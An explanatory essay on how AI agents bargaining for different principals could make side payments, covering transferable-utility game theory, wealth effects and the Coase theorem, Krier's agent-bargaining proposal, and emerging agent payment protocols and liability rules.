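# What AI agents acting for different principals could pay one another with

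## What a side payment requires

A side payment is a transfer of value from one party to an agreement to another, beyond what the agreement itself provides, made because the recipient would otherwise refuse to agree. Firms, governments and individuals routinely make such payments. The first formal models of them date from 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published their theory of games.

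AI agents, software systems that carry out tasks with some independence, may soon negotiate many of these payments. An agent's principal is the person, firm or state it bargains for, and payments come out of or go into the principal's wealth. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) expect agents that search, negotiate and transact for people to reduce the cost of doing business dramatically. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that parties who can bargain at little expense will tend to find arrangements that benefit all of them. The parties must still choose what to pay with. Ordinary money is the obvious choice, but agents could also hand over cryptocurrency, claims on computing power or, where the principals are states, resources and territory.

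Suppose two shipping firms use the same crane at a port, and each has an agent that manages its bookings. Firm A holds the morning slot and firm B the afternoon slot. B is shipping fruit and would save $900 by unloading first, while A would lose $500 by waiting. Swapping slots would leave the firms $400 better off in total, but A's agent has no reason to agree, because A would lose money. If B also pays A $700, each firm gains $200. Any payment between $500 and $900 leaves neither firm worse off. The $500 is A's willingness to accept, the least it would take to give up the slot, and the $900 is B's willingness to pay, the most it would give to get it.

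### Two separate assumptions

That arithmetic depends on two assumptions, which Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, a handbook chapter, take care to keep apart. One is a rule of the game: the parties may transfer money in addition to anything that the outcome itself gives them. The other is a property of each party's preferences, namely that its utility has the form

U(x, m) = u(x) + m

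Here x is the outcome, m is the change in the party's money (negative if the party pays), and u(x) measures how good the outcome is for that party. Economists call this quasilinear utility, and game theorists call it transferable utility.

Let x0 be the starting situation, in this case the slots as booked. A party with outcome x and money m has utility u(x) + m. It would have the same utility in the starting situation if its money were m + u(x) − u(x0). The party's willingness to pay for the move from x0 to x is therefore u(x) − u(x0). This difference is 900 for B and −500 for A, so A must receive at least 500 to be no worse off.

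The difference does not contain m, so a party with these preferences would pay the same amount for a change whether it were rich or poor, and would demand the same amount to give the change up. Kaneko and Wooders prove that, when payments are free and everyone's utility has this form, an agreement is Pareto-optimal (nobody can gain without somebody losing) exactly when it maximises the sum of the u(x) terms. The parties can then pick the outcome with the largest total, which does not depend on who held the money to begin with, and settle the shares in money afterwards.

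Not all preferences fit. Kaneko and Wooders list four conditions and prove that together they are necessary and sufficient:

- The party can rank every combination of outcome and money consistently.
- It prefers more money to less.
- Some sum of money makes up for any change in the outcome.
- If it is indifferent between two combinations, it stays indifferent when the same amount of money is added to both.

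A party that regards some outcome as beyond price fails the third condition. The formula relies most on the fourth, that a party's preferences among outcomes do not depend on how much money it has. People with more money are often willing to give up more of it for the outcome they prefer, in which case the formula is only an approximation.

Neither assumption implies the other. Committee members may have quasilinear preferences even though the law forbids them to buy votes, and two traders may be free to pay each other even though their preferences change with their wealth.

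### A vote among three players

Kaneko and Wooders illustrate the rule about payments with an example in which three players with quasilinear utility choose between outcomes x and y by majority vote. Players 1 and 2 each value x at 10 and y at 0, while player 3 values x at 0 and y at 15.

| What happens | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x wins, no payments | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
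| y wins, no payments | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| x wins, players 1 and 2 each pay 5 to player 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| y wins, player 3 pays 11 to player 1 | 11 | 0 | 4 | 15 |

If the rules forbid payments, only the first two rows are possible, and players 1 and 2 vote for x. If the rules permit payments, the players' preferences stay the same, but they can reach any division of the 20 that leaves nobody below zero, including (5, 5, 10).

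Players 1 and 2 already have a majority, but they would still pay player 3, for the reason shown in the last row. Player 3 can offer player 1 a payment of 11 to vote for y, which is more than player 1 gets from x. Player 2 would then get nothing, and so has reason to make a counter-offer. The bidding has no natural end. For a division to be safe from such offers, players 1 and 2 must together receive at least 20, players 1 and 3 at least 15, and players 2 and 3 at least 15. These amounts add up to 50 and count each player twice, so the three players need at least 25 between them, but there are only 20 to share. Game theorists say that the core, the set of divisions that no group can improve on by breaking away, is empty.

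So allowing payments can make a stable outcome unstable. In a variant by Kaneko and Wooders where player 3 has no stake in y, the only stable result is x with no payments. Between two parties, as in the crane case, any division is stable if it wastes nothing and leaves each at least as well off as it would be alone. Markets that match buyers with sellers one to one also have stable divisions, which need payments only within each matched pair. Agents that bargain for three or more principals at once have less assurance of a stable outcome.

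### What a dollar is worth to each party

A side payment requires only that each party value money at a constant rate over the range of the payment, and the two rates may differ. In *Measurable, Transferable, Comparable Utility and Money* (1966), the economist Martin Shubik considered two people, one of whom gains 2 units of utility from each unit of money while the other gains 3. When one pays the other four units of money instead of one, the payer loses four times as much utility and the recipient gains four times as much. "Transferable utility" therefore doesn't mean, as people sometimes assume, that satisfaction itself passes from the payer to the recipient, so that a dollar would have to please both equally.

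In the crane example, suppose that a dollar adds 2 points to A's scale and 3 points to B's. A loses 1,000 points by waiting, and B gains 2,700 by going first. Each firm's agent divides by its own rate, which gives $500 for A and $900 for B, as before. Nobody has to compare A's points with B's, and nobody could, because multiplying every value on either scale by the same positive number wouldn't change any of that firm's choices.

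Adding up people's satisfaction requires comparing it between them. In another of Shubik's examples, two people divide a stock of goods so as to maximise the sum of their utilities. On one choice of scale everything goes to the second person, but if the first person's scale is multiplied by 100, everything goes to the first. The $400 gain in the crane case avoids this problem because it is a sum of dollars, but for the same reason it isn't evidence that the swap increases total satisfaction.

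When a deal's results are known, a party only needs to trade money against outcomes at a rate that does not depend on how much money it holds. When the results are uncertain, the party must also be neutral towards risk in money, so that an even chance of $400 or $600 is as good to it as a sure $500. Kaneko and Wooders add this as an assumption and defend it for recurring situations in which a party can borrow and lend freely to smooth out small gains and losses, so that only the average matters. This defence applies much better to an agent that makes thousands of small payments than to one that negotiates a single large settlement.

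### How large the payment may be

The value of an extra dollar cannot stay constant over an unlimited range. Shubik recalls the old puzzle of a coin game that pays $2 if the first head comes on the first toss, $4 if it comes on the second, $8 if it comes on the third, and so on. The expected payout is infinite, so someone who valued every extra dollar equally would pay any price to play, yet hardly anyone would pay much.

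Kaneko and Wooders accordingly attach a condition to the quasilinear formula: payments and receipts "must be small relative to incomes". They treat the absence of wealth effects as a local approximation, which is reasonable when each party's income is large compared with any transfer the deal could involve. A payment of $700 between two large shipping firms easily meets the condition. If A were a single boat owner who earned $700 a month, the payment might change how much A cared about the slot. Where such effects are not negligible, Kaneko and Wooders recommend replacing the single total with a list of the results each group can reach, which requires more complicated mathematics.

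A simpler obstacle is that the payer may not have the money. B may value the morning slot at $900 but have only $300. Kalai (2007), in the survey *Games in Coalitional Form*, calls the transferable-utility description accurate assuming the players have enough funds to make the transfers. Qin, Shapley and Shubik (2009), in *Marshallian Money, Welfare, and Side-Payments*, analyse how adding money that everyone values at a constant rate turns a market without side payments into one with them. This happens once there is "enough money" and it is "well distributed". A large total supply does not help if the party that ought to pay holds little of it. The problem grows with the number of parties, because a deal may require one principal to compensate many others with transfers far beyond its budget.

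Shubik thought it more plausible that trustees and other fiduciaries, who handle other people's money, would value each dollar equally than that individuals spending their own money would, though he left this as an open empirical question. An AI agent that spends from a principal's account is in a similar position and may well value each dollar equally. If the principal does not, the agent will agree to payments that the principal would have refused.

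### Five questions for any medium

The money in these models is idealised. Kaneko and Wooders define it as a perfectly divisible commodity that buys other goods outside the model, and they assume it moves between parties without loss. Real media of payment fall short of this in different ways, which five questions help identify.

1. Is its value to the recipient proportional to the amount? The second hundred dollars should be worth as much to A as the first. An asset that A can use only up to a point fails this test beyond that point.

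2. Does the recipient gain what the payer loses, when each measures it in money? Suppose that B pays in something worth only 60 cents to A for every dollar it costs B. B must then give up about $833 to provide A with $500, and only about $67 of the $400 gain is left. Below roughly 56 cents, no payment makes the swap worthwhile for both firms.

3. Can the payer divide it? Shubik describes two heirs to a painting worth 100 to one and 80 to the other, which they may not sell. Cutting it up destroys it. A lottery weighted to treat them equally gives each an expected value of about 44. If the heirs have enough divisible money, the first can keep the painting and pay the second 50, which leaves both with 50. A payment that comes only in large, indivisible pieces brings the original problem back.

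4. Can the payer deliver it, and can the recipient check that it has arrived? A payment that fails here is little better than a promise. The researchers behind *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), a study of bargaining between agents built on language models, regard promises between such agents as cheap talk. Operators can start and shut down agents at will, so an agent may lack the lasting reputation that makes a human trader's word worth something.

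5. Can the parties tie it to a condition? If A gives up the morning slot before B pays, A carries the risk that B will not pay, and if B pays first the risk is B's. A medium that moves only when the other side has performed would remove that risk, provided that someone or something can tell whether it has.

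## How the principal's wealth changes what a payment is worth

Firm B in the crane example would pay up to $900 for the morning slot however much money it had, but a person with only $2,000 would find it harder to part with $900 than a person with $2 million would.

A more general description of preferences allows for this by replacing the m in the quasilinear formula with a function of wealth:

U(x, w) = v(x) + u(w)

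Here w is the party's wealth, v(x) is how good outcome x is for that party, and u(w) is how good it is to have that much wealth. Economists usually assume that u rises with w, but ever more slowly, because people spend their first dollars on what they need most. The slope of u at w, written u′(w), is the value of one more dollar.

### What a payment costs the payer

A party that pays p out of wealth w loses u(w) − u(w − p). If the payment is not too large, a standard expansion (a Taylor series cut off after two terms) gives

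u(w) − u(w − p) ≈ u′(w)·p − ½·u″(w)·p²

where u″(w) is the rate at which the slope changes. It is negative, because the curve flattens, so the last term adds to the cost. Economists measure the bend of the curve by relative risk aversion, r = −w·u″(w)/u′(w), which is roughly the percentage by which the value of a dollar falls when wealth rises by 1 percent. Putting r into the expansion gives

cost of paying p ≈ u′(w)·p·(1 + r·p/2w)

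If every dollar were worth as much as the first one paid, paying p would reduce the payer's utility by u′(w)·p. The term r·p/2w increases this loss because each further dollar comes out of a smaller amount of wealth. For a party that receives p, the term has a minus sign because each further dollar adds to a larger amount of wealth.

A party therefore values money linearly when r is zero or when the payment is a tiny share of its wealth. If r is 1, a payment of 2 percent of wealth carries a surcharge of 1 percent, which most principals could ignore. If r is 4, a payment of only half a percent of wealth carries the same 1 percent surcharge. The table shows the surcharge for a party with $100,000 and logarithmic utility, u(w) = ln w, for which r is 1.

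| Payment | Surcharge by the formula | Exact surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| $1,000 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| $10,000 | 5% | 5.4% |
| $50,000 | 25% | 38.6% |

The formula works well up to about a tenth of wealth and gives too low a value after that. The right figure for wealth, w, also depends on how much money the person can get in time. Someone who owns a $100,000 house, has $2,000 in the bank and cannot borrow will treat a bill due tomorrow as if w were much closer to $2,000.

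Robert Willig reached a similar result in *Consumer's Surplus Without Apology* (1976). Economists commonly measure what a lower price is worth to a buyer by the consumer surplus, an area under the demand curve, which critics said ignores the effect of income on demand. Willig showed that a surplus of A differs from what the buyer would pay for the lower price by a fraction of about η·A/2m, where m is the buyer's income and η is the percentage by which purchases rise when income rises by 1 percent. If η is 1 and the gain is worth a tenth of the buyer's income, the error is about 5 percent. The expression has the same form as r·p/2w because, when preferences have the form v(x) + u(w), r is also the percentage by which willingness to pay for a small outcome rises when wealth rises by 1 percent.

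Alfred Marshall had made the point less formally decades earlier, when he neglected such effects for goods like tea, on which people spend little of their income. Lozada (2020), in *Consumer Surplus, the Coase Theorem, and the Lack of a Unique Objectively Efficient Allocation*, looks at the opposite case, a consumer who has a quarter of a pound of cheese and one dollar left for everything else. Measured by the ordinary demand curve, going up to a third of a pound is worth about 29 cents, but this consumer would pay at most 25 cents, so the usual measure is 15 percent too high. Lozada thinks exactly quasilinear preferences are of no practical interest, because almost nothing except perhaps pencils or salt fits them. The objection has little force against Kaneko and Wooders, who confine the formula to payments that are small relative to incomes.

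### Small stakes

Many people would refuse a coin toss in which they stood to lose $100 or win $110. The curvature of u cannot explain this, so it isn't evidence that a dollar's value changes over such small sums. Someone with $100,000 and logarithmic utility would accept the bet for any prize above $100.10. Someone with the same wealth would refuse a prize of $110 only if r were at least about 90.

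*Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000) shows that such curvature has absurd consequences. Suppose a person with wealth W refuses an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. The dollars between W and W + 11 must then be worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as those between W − 10 and W. Because each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before, the dollar at W + 11 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the dollar at W − 10. If the person would also refuse the bet when $21 richer, the dollar at W + 32 is worth at most about 5/6 as much as the dollar at W − 10. If the person keeps refusing as their wealth rises, the value of a dollar falls to at most 1/2,000 of what it was after $880. A person who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum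 at all.

The result holds even if the person refuses the small bet only below a certain level of wealth. If someone turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever their wealth is below $350,000, then at $340,000 they must also turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670. Rabin concludes that anyone whose attitude to risk comes only from the curvature of u should be almost neutral towards risks of $10, $100, $1,000 or even more.

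He attributes the refusals instead to loss aversion. People dislike a loss from their current position more than they like an equal gain. In side payments, a gap between a person's buying price and selling price can therefore come from a wealth effect or from loss aversion. When the payment is small, the wealth effect almost disappears but loss aversion remains, so a person who would pay $5 for an hour's quiet and demand $10 to give it up is not showing a wealth effect.

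### Buying prices and selling prices

When the stakes are large, wealth effects alone open a wide gap. Take a householder with $100,000 and logarithmic utility who lives beside a haulage yard, and let v be the utility of having quiet nights. If the householder has to buy the quiet, the most they would pay is the p for which v + ln(w − p) equals ln w. If they already have a right to it, the least they would accept to give it up is the a for which ln(w + a) equals v + ln w. The solutions are

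willingness to pay = w(1 − e^−v)
willingness to accept = w(e^v − 1)

If quiet is worth 0.01 units of utility, the householder would pay at most about $995 for it and accept at least about $1,005 to give it up. If it is worth 0.5, they would pay at most about $39,347 and accept at least about $64,872. The most they would pay can never exceed their fortune, but the least they would accept has no such limit.

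Now suppose that the haulage company would gain $50,000 from working at night and is large enough to value money linearly. If the householder has the right to quiet, the company would have to offer at least $64,872, which is more than night work is worth to it, so there is no night work. If the company has the right to make noise, it will not give up night work for less than $50,000, but the householder will pay at most $39,347, so the lorries run at night. Even if both sides had perfect agents that bargained at no cost, the result would depend on who held the right at the start. The same is true of any gain to the company between $39,347 and $64,872. If quiet were worth only 0.01, this range would be $10 wide.

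Both results make sense given their starting positions, because no further deal could make one side better off without making the other worse off. The householder who owns the right is richer than the one who doesn't, because they could sell it.

### Why Coase's claim needs the absence of wealth effects

The principal's wealth matters for an argument behind much of the hope for bargaining between agents. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, considered a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbouring farm and destroy crops. Suppose a third steer would do $3 of extra damage. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, the $3 is part of the cost of keeping the steer. If it does not, the farmer would pay up to $3 to keep the steer away, and a cattle-raiser who keeps it gives up that $3. The steer costs the same either way, so the herd ends up the same size. Coase concluded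 that when bargaining costs nothing, the legal position does not change the outcome.

The Coase theorem combines two claims. The first is that the parties will reach an efficient, or Pareto-optimal, result. The second, called invariance, is that they will reach the same result whoever holds the right. In the haulage example, the first claim holds but the second does not.

Coase's own example avoids this problem because both parties are businesses and the damage is to crops with a market price. The farmer is $3 worse off whether he pays $3 or loses $3 worth of crops. The problem arises when one party is a consumer, because the price they put on quiet or clean air depends on what they can afford. According to Medema (2016), this criticism led a number of later commentators to add "income effects aside" when they stated the theorem.

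Hurwicz (1995), in *What is the Coase Theorem?*, asked which preferences make the amount of pollution independent of who initially holds the pollution rights. He studied one polluter and one neighbour who care about money and pollution and trade pollution rights at a market price. Francis Edgeworth had shown in 1891 that the amount doesn't depend on the initial rights if both parties have quasilinear preferences, and Hurwicz argued that this condition is also necessary.

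Chipman and Tian (2012), in *Detrimental Externalities, Pollution Rights, and the "Coase Theorem"*, question this and give a different necessary and sufficient condition. They disagree with Hurwicz about an example he had found himself, a pair of cubic utility functions for which the amount of pollution stays constant. Hurwicz dismissed it because the choice of one party's function restricted the choice of the other's. Chipman and Tian reply that some relationship between the two functions is to be expected when the amount of pollution stays constant. The dispute makes little practical difference for agents that bargain on behalf of strangers, because two strangers' preferences will match in the required way only by chance, whereas quasilinear preferences guarantee invariance for any pair.

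### The same preference at different levels of wealth

In the logarithmic formulas, the payment limits are proportional to the principal's wealth. The table gives the limits for three principals who care equally about an outcome, meaning that each would give up the same share of their wealth for it.

| Wealth | Pays at most, if v = 0.01 | Accepts at least, if v = 0.01 | Pays at most, if v = 0.5 | Accepts at least, if v = 0.5 |
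|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $99.50 | $100.50 | $3,935 | $6,487 |
| $100,000 | $995 | $1,005 | $39,347 | $64,872 |
| $10 million | $99,502 | $100,502 | $3,934,693 | $6,487,213 |

The principal with $10 million offers a thousand times as much as the one with $10,000 if r is 1. For small outcomes, and a curve with the same r at every level of wealth, the factor is 1,000 raised to the power r, so it is about 32 if r is one half and a million if r is 2.

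A richer principal can therefore win with a much weaker preference. Suppose that the poorer principal's v is 0.1 and the richer one's is 0.0002, five hundred times smaller. The poorer would pay at most $952, almost a tenth of everything they own. The richer would pay up to $2,000, a fiftieth of 1 percent of their wealth. If the poorer principal already holds the right, they would sell it for anything above $1,052. The richer principal gets the outcome in both cases, but the poorer one is paid only if they held the right to begin with. So the rights a poor principal starts with are often worth more to them than the opportunity to bargain.

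### Krier's proposal and the advantage of the rich

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, makes the most developed case for putting such bargaining at the centre of social life. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* describes a society in which everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them continuously. A delivery company's agent, planning a route down a street where a child has asthma, would find that the family's agent had set a high price for diesel fumes. The company's agent would then pay the fee or send the truck another way. A developer who wanted to put up an ugly building would have to find a price that all the homeowners accepted. Krier expects agents to make such deals easy enough to be worth striking.

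The obvious objection is that the rich would buy most outcomes. Krier accepts its premise, writing that "outcomes aren't invariant to initial property rights because wealth influences willingness to pay". He gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash immediately. He offers several kinds of reply to the objection, some stronger than others.

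Part of Krier's answer is to take some questions out of the market. Agents would bargain with money over commercial matters such as delivery routes, but each person would get an equal vote on community values such as the character of a neighbourhood. Equal votes remove the advantage of wealth wherever they are used. But someone must still decide which questions to put to a vote, and Krier's own examples show how hard that is. He names neighbourhood character as a matter for equal votes, yet his developer buys the neighbours' consent to the ugly building.

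He also proposes baseline agent services for people on low incomes, modelled on public defenders, or vouchers like those that pay for schools in Sweden. He expects the cost of agents to fall towards zero, and remarks that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) are less confident in *Agentic Inequality*. They point out that providers charge more for stronger models and that wealthier users can run many agents in parallel, although they accept that a good-enough tier may serve most ordinary purposes. One reader of Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute site similarly objected that a world of contracts for everything might still favour the rich, because they would have better agents.

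Better agents and greater wealth help in different ways, though. In the crane example, both firms would have accepted any payment between $500 and $900, and a more skilful agent would win its principal a larger part of that range. Wealth sets the ends of the range. A household with $10,000 would pay at most $99.50 for an outcome worth 0.01 to it, even with the best agent. Giving poor principals skilled agents for free would therefore protect them from bad bargains but wouldn't help them outbid richer principals.

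Krier's suggestion of "agent wealth", a base allocation that people could spend as they liked, goes further because it changes the limits themselves. If the allocation were as good as cash, giving everyone $10,000 would double the poorer principal's offers in the table and reduce the gap with the richest from 1,000 times to about 500 times. Krier does not discuss redistribution on the scale needed to close most of the gap.

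Agents might be able to form coalitions almost instantly, so ten thousand residents near a planned factory could jointly name a price for accepting its pollution. If each had $10,000 and would accept the harm for about 1% of their wealth, their combined price would be about $1 million. A hundred residents with $10 million each, who minded the pollution just as much, would ask for about $10 million. The factory would go to the poorer district and harm a hundred times as many people. Those people would have agreed to it and would be no worse off in their own judgment, which is better than a factory that pays them nothing. Whether the result is fair depends on whether their poverty was fair to begin with. Lozada makes the general point that observers who disagree about the right distribution of income will also disagree about which result is efficient.

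Krier takes a similar view. He calls the initial allocation of rights a constitutional choice, leaves it to existing law and democratic politics, and expects agents to make it easier to see and contest. On this view, agents can greatly increase the number of deals, but people have to use other means to decide what each party starts with.

### Firms and public bodies

An extra dollar can be worth more to a firm when it has less cash. Kenneth Froot, David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein explained why in *Risk Management* (1993). Outside finance usually costs a firm more than its own cash, partly because lenders and new shareholders know less about its prospects than its managers do, and the extra cost per dollar rises as the firm raises more. A firm that pays out cash must then raise more expensive money or give up some profitable investment. In their model, the value of the firm is a curved function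 of its cash, with the same shape as u(w), even if its owners do not mind risk.

Suppose a firm has committed all its cash to an investment, and raising p million dollars from outside costs it an extra 0.05p² million in fees and worse terms. A payment of $1 million then costs the firm $1.05 million, and a payment of $4 million costs it $4.8 million. In general, paying p million costs p(1 + 0.05p) million, which has the form of the curvature formula. For modest payments, the firm behaves like a person with logarithmic utility and a fortune of $10 million, whatever its factories are worth. It would pay about $954,000 for an outcome worth $1 million, but would demand the full $1 million to give that outcome up, because extra cash is worth only its face value once the investment is funded.

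A rival of the same size with cash to spare would bid the full $1 million. An agent negotiating with a firm therefore cannot tell from the firm's size the most it will pay, and the same firm may offer less in a month when it is short of cash.

Governments have large revenues, so almost any side payment is a small share of them. But the body that negotiates usually controls only one budget. In the United States, federal agencies may not spend more than Congress has appropriated, and they must generally hand money they receive to the Treasury. No cash payment would compensate such an agency for giving up something it values, even if the government as a whole would gladly accept the money. The agency may still accept equipment or services it can use itself.

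Deadlines also change what money is worth to a principal. If a department's appropriation lapses at the end of the year, a dollar that was valuable to it in spring may be worth almost nothing to it on the last day. Whoever sets up an agent to negotiate for a public body has to decide whether the agent's principal is the department or the state, because the two would accept different deals.

### What the principal values and what the agent was told

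The limits described so far apply to the principal. An AI agent acts on its instructions, and the simplest instruction is to get as much money as possible, counting each outcome at a fixed dollar value. An agent following this instruction treats every dollar as worth the same, whatever the principal's preferences are.

The householder in the earlier example has $100,000, and quiet nights are worth 0.5 to them. At that level of wealth one dollar is worth 0.00001, so an agent that converts at this rate would value quiet at $50,000. If the company were willing to stop night work for $45,000, the agent would pay. The householder would then have quiet and $55,000, which is as bad for them as keeping the noise and losing about $9,300. If the householder instead held the right to quiet and the company offered $55,000 for it, the agent would sell, although the householder would have refused anything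 below $64,872.

Small payments still cause the problem if there are enough of them. Suppose the agent buys fifty outcomes worth 0.01 each and pays its limit of $1,000 for each one. It spends $50,000 on outcomes that together justify at most $39,347. A principal making the choices in person would lower the limit as the money ran down, from $995 for the first outcome to about $610 for the fiftieth, unless new income arrived. Linearity therefore depends on the total spent between pay days.

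Instructions can also make an agent too cautious. Rabin discusses a bet with an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200, which many people would refuse if offered it once. A hundred such bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and only one chance in 2,300 of losing any money. An agent that copied its principal's dislike of losses and judged each bet separately would turn down all hundred. Krier leaves open whether agents should correct such habits or represent them faithfully. The case for correcting this one is strong when an agent makes many independent small deals, because the principal would probably choose differently if shown the whole series.

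Most principals will also give their agent a spending cap, which protects them from the worst errors. Up to the cap, the agent values each dollar as it was instructed to, but it treats no outcome as worth going even a dollar over. If the instruction is to get the best result for $800 or less, with no credit for money left over, the agent has no reason to save and would spend all $800 for a trivial improvement.

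A spending cap can make the outcome depend on who holds the right, even when the stakes are small relative to the principal's wealth. Suppose that an outcome is worth about $1,000 to the principal, that the other side would gain $900 from preventing it, and that the agent may spend no more than $800. If the principal holds the right, the agent rightly refuses $900 and the outcome happens. If the other side holds the right, it needs at least $900, the agent can offer only $800, and the outcome does not happen. This is true whatever the principal's wealth, because the cap lowers the agent's buying price but not its selling price.

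The principal can reduce both kinds of error by stating limits as shares of remaining wealth, with a check on the agent's total spending so far. With r at 1, the surcharge reaches 1 percent when payments total 2 percent of wealth, or $2,000 for the householder. An agent that stopped at that point and asked its principal would make few costly mistakes of either kind, while one that refused to go further without asking would lose deals the principal wanted.

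## Ordinary money paid from a principal's account

A spending cap protects a principal only if something other than the agent enforces it. When an agent pays in ordinary money, banks, card networks and payment processors do the enforcing. Since 2025 these companies and several AI developers have been writing rules for purchases by agents. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes an open standard that the payment processor created with OpenAI and Meta. Visa, Mastercard and American Express each have their own schemes.

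Few agents pay this way yet. Luke Gebb, an American Express executive, told Fortune in April 2026 that there had probably been as many press releases about agents' purchases as transactions. In November Visa was still testing such purchases with more than 140 companies. An agent bought a cup of coffee in a live transaction that Mastercard ran with the payments group Ant International, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*.

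### From instruction to settlement

Suppose firm B pays its $700 for the morning crane slot by card. The protocols are designed for a customer buying from a merchant, so firm A has to sell the slot as the merchant. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the payment would go roughly as follows.

1. B's agent drafts two open mandates, and B's manager approves them on a screen that runs on ordinary code, with no language model involved. The checkout mandate sets out what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate how it may pay, for example up to $900 on the company card. Both contain the agent's cryptographic key, so that no other agent can use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
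2. The two agents bargain, which AP2 does not cover. Once they agree on $700, A's system signs a record of the sale.
3. B's agent signs closed mandates for that sale. These contain a hash, a short code computed from A's record, which would no longer match if anyone changed the price or the slot.
4. The credential provider, the company that supplies the card details, checks the payment mandate against the manager's limits and releases a credential for this purchase. A checks the checkout mandate. Both must use ordinary code for these checks, because AP2's designers treat any agent run by a language model as a potential attacker.
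5. A's payment processor sends the charge through the card network to B's bank, which approves or declines it within seconds. Approval only reserves the money. A usually receives it a day or more later.
6. A and its processor return signed receipts, which either firm can use as evidence in a dispute.

There are two mandates because they protect different parties. In the terms of UCP, a commerce protocol that works with AP2, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds. The separation also helps B in bargaining, because A need not see the $900 limit, which belongs in the payment mandate that the credential provider checks. If A's agent knew the limit, it could hold out for $900.

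B could lose more than $900 if its agent used the same open mandate for several sales. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again until it has received a rejection of the previous attempt. Because this rule relies on the agent to follow it, a careful principal would also want the credential provider to count the mandate's uses. AP2 also does not cover one agent passing its authority to another, which could easily happen if a firm's main agent handed each negotiation to a helper.

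The Agentic Commerce Protocol uses a narrower kind of permission. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, OpenAI sends the buyer's card details to the merchant's payment processor, which returns a token for a single purchase. The fields in the protocol's *Delegate payment* tie the token to a maximum amount, a currency, one merchant, one checkout session and an expiry time. Because the checkout session must already exist, the design suits a principal who approves each deal. AP2's open mandates, by contrast, let an agent agree to a price its principal has never seen.

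The card networks concentrate on proving what the customer approved. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, links the customer to a cryptographic key and shows each party only the part of the instructions it needs. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, says AP2 defines the user's permission and Verifiable Intent proves it. Google and Mastercard have contributed both to the FIDO Alliance, where members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group working on payments. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, has proposed services to let the parties to a payment register and look up what a consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

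American Express published a similar framework in October 2026 but told reporters it had no live integrations, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines, introduced in June, comes closer to what firms A and B need. A business gives its agents credentials with spending limits that apply at payment, and the seller can see which business an agent represents. In a Singapore pilot, an agent used it to buy digital services.

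### Who is responsible for the agent's deal

The $700 belongs to B until it moves to A. The agent has permission to spend the money but never owns it. The agent also cannot owe anything, because the law does not recognise software as a person. Nirav Kamdar, chief technology officer of Amazon Pay, told an Indian banking conference that responsibility must lie with the human or regulated company the agent acts for, as Lukka (2026) reports in *BFSI Summit*.

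B can be bound by a deal none of its staff has read. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that almost every American state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did. A company may also have to honour what its software tells people. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

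If B's agent promises A $1,000 when its limit is $900, the credential provider should refuse the payment, but B might still owe the money. With human agents, courts ask whether the principal gave the other side reason to believe that the agent had authority. A could argue that B did this by sending an agent to bargain and keeping its limit secret. Courts have not settled how far this reasoning applies to AI agents, so a firm would be wise to state beforehand that no deal binds it until the payment mandate has passed its checks.

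An agent can also stay within every limit and buy the wrong thing, such as a slot on a day when B has no ship in port. In a benchmark that Visa published in 2026, 22 AI models failed 42.8 percent of runs on 15 shopping tasks in which they had to find out what a customer needed. About half of the failed runs still ended in a purchase. Visa sells products meant to make such purchases safer, so it has an interest in showing that those products are needed.

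American Express plans to cover some of these mistakes. Under the terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, a holder of an eligible US card could claim for a purchase that departed from the instructions they had approved, provided they had first tried to return it and the agent was registered with the company. Claims may fail where the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" product. An instruction to get a fair price for a crane slot would probably count as subjective too.

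Credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes. In the United States, a credit card customer can dispute a charge for goods that were not as agreed. Federal debit card rules mainly cover unauthorised transfers. They generally exclude transfers by someone the customer gave access to the account, unless the customer has told the bank to stop that person's transfers. A bank could argue that this exclusion applies to an agent with the customer's password.

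Some banks have written that position into their terms. Wells Fargo (from 24 November 2026) and Chase (from 1 January 2027) treat whatever a customer's agent does in an account as authorised by the customer, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab also bar outside agents from moving money in customers' accounts. These measures apply to agents that log in as the customer. An agent with a mandate and a single-use credential doesn't need the customer's password, which is a good reason to prefer mandates.

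Firms have less protection than consumers. For wire transfers, American commercial law generally lets a bank treat a payment order as the customer's own if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure that both had agreed to. The firm then bears the loss unless it can recover the money from someone else. Wagner and Mushahwar, in *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, advise companies to sign contracts that give them access to an agent's logs, since a dispute may depend on who can prove what the company approved.

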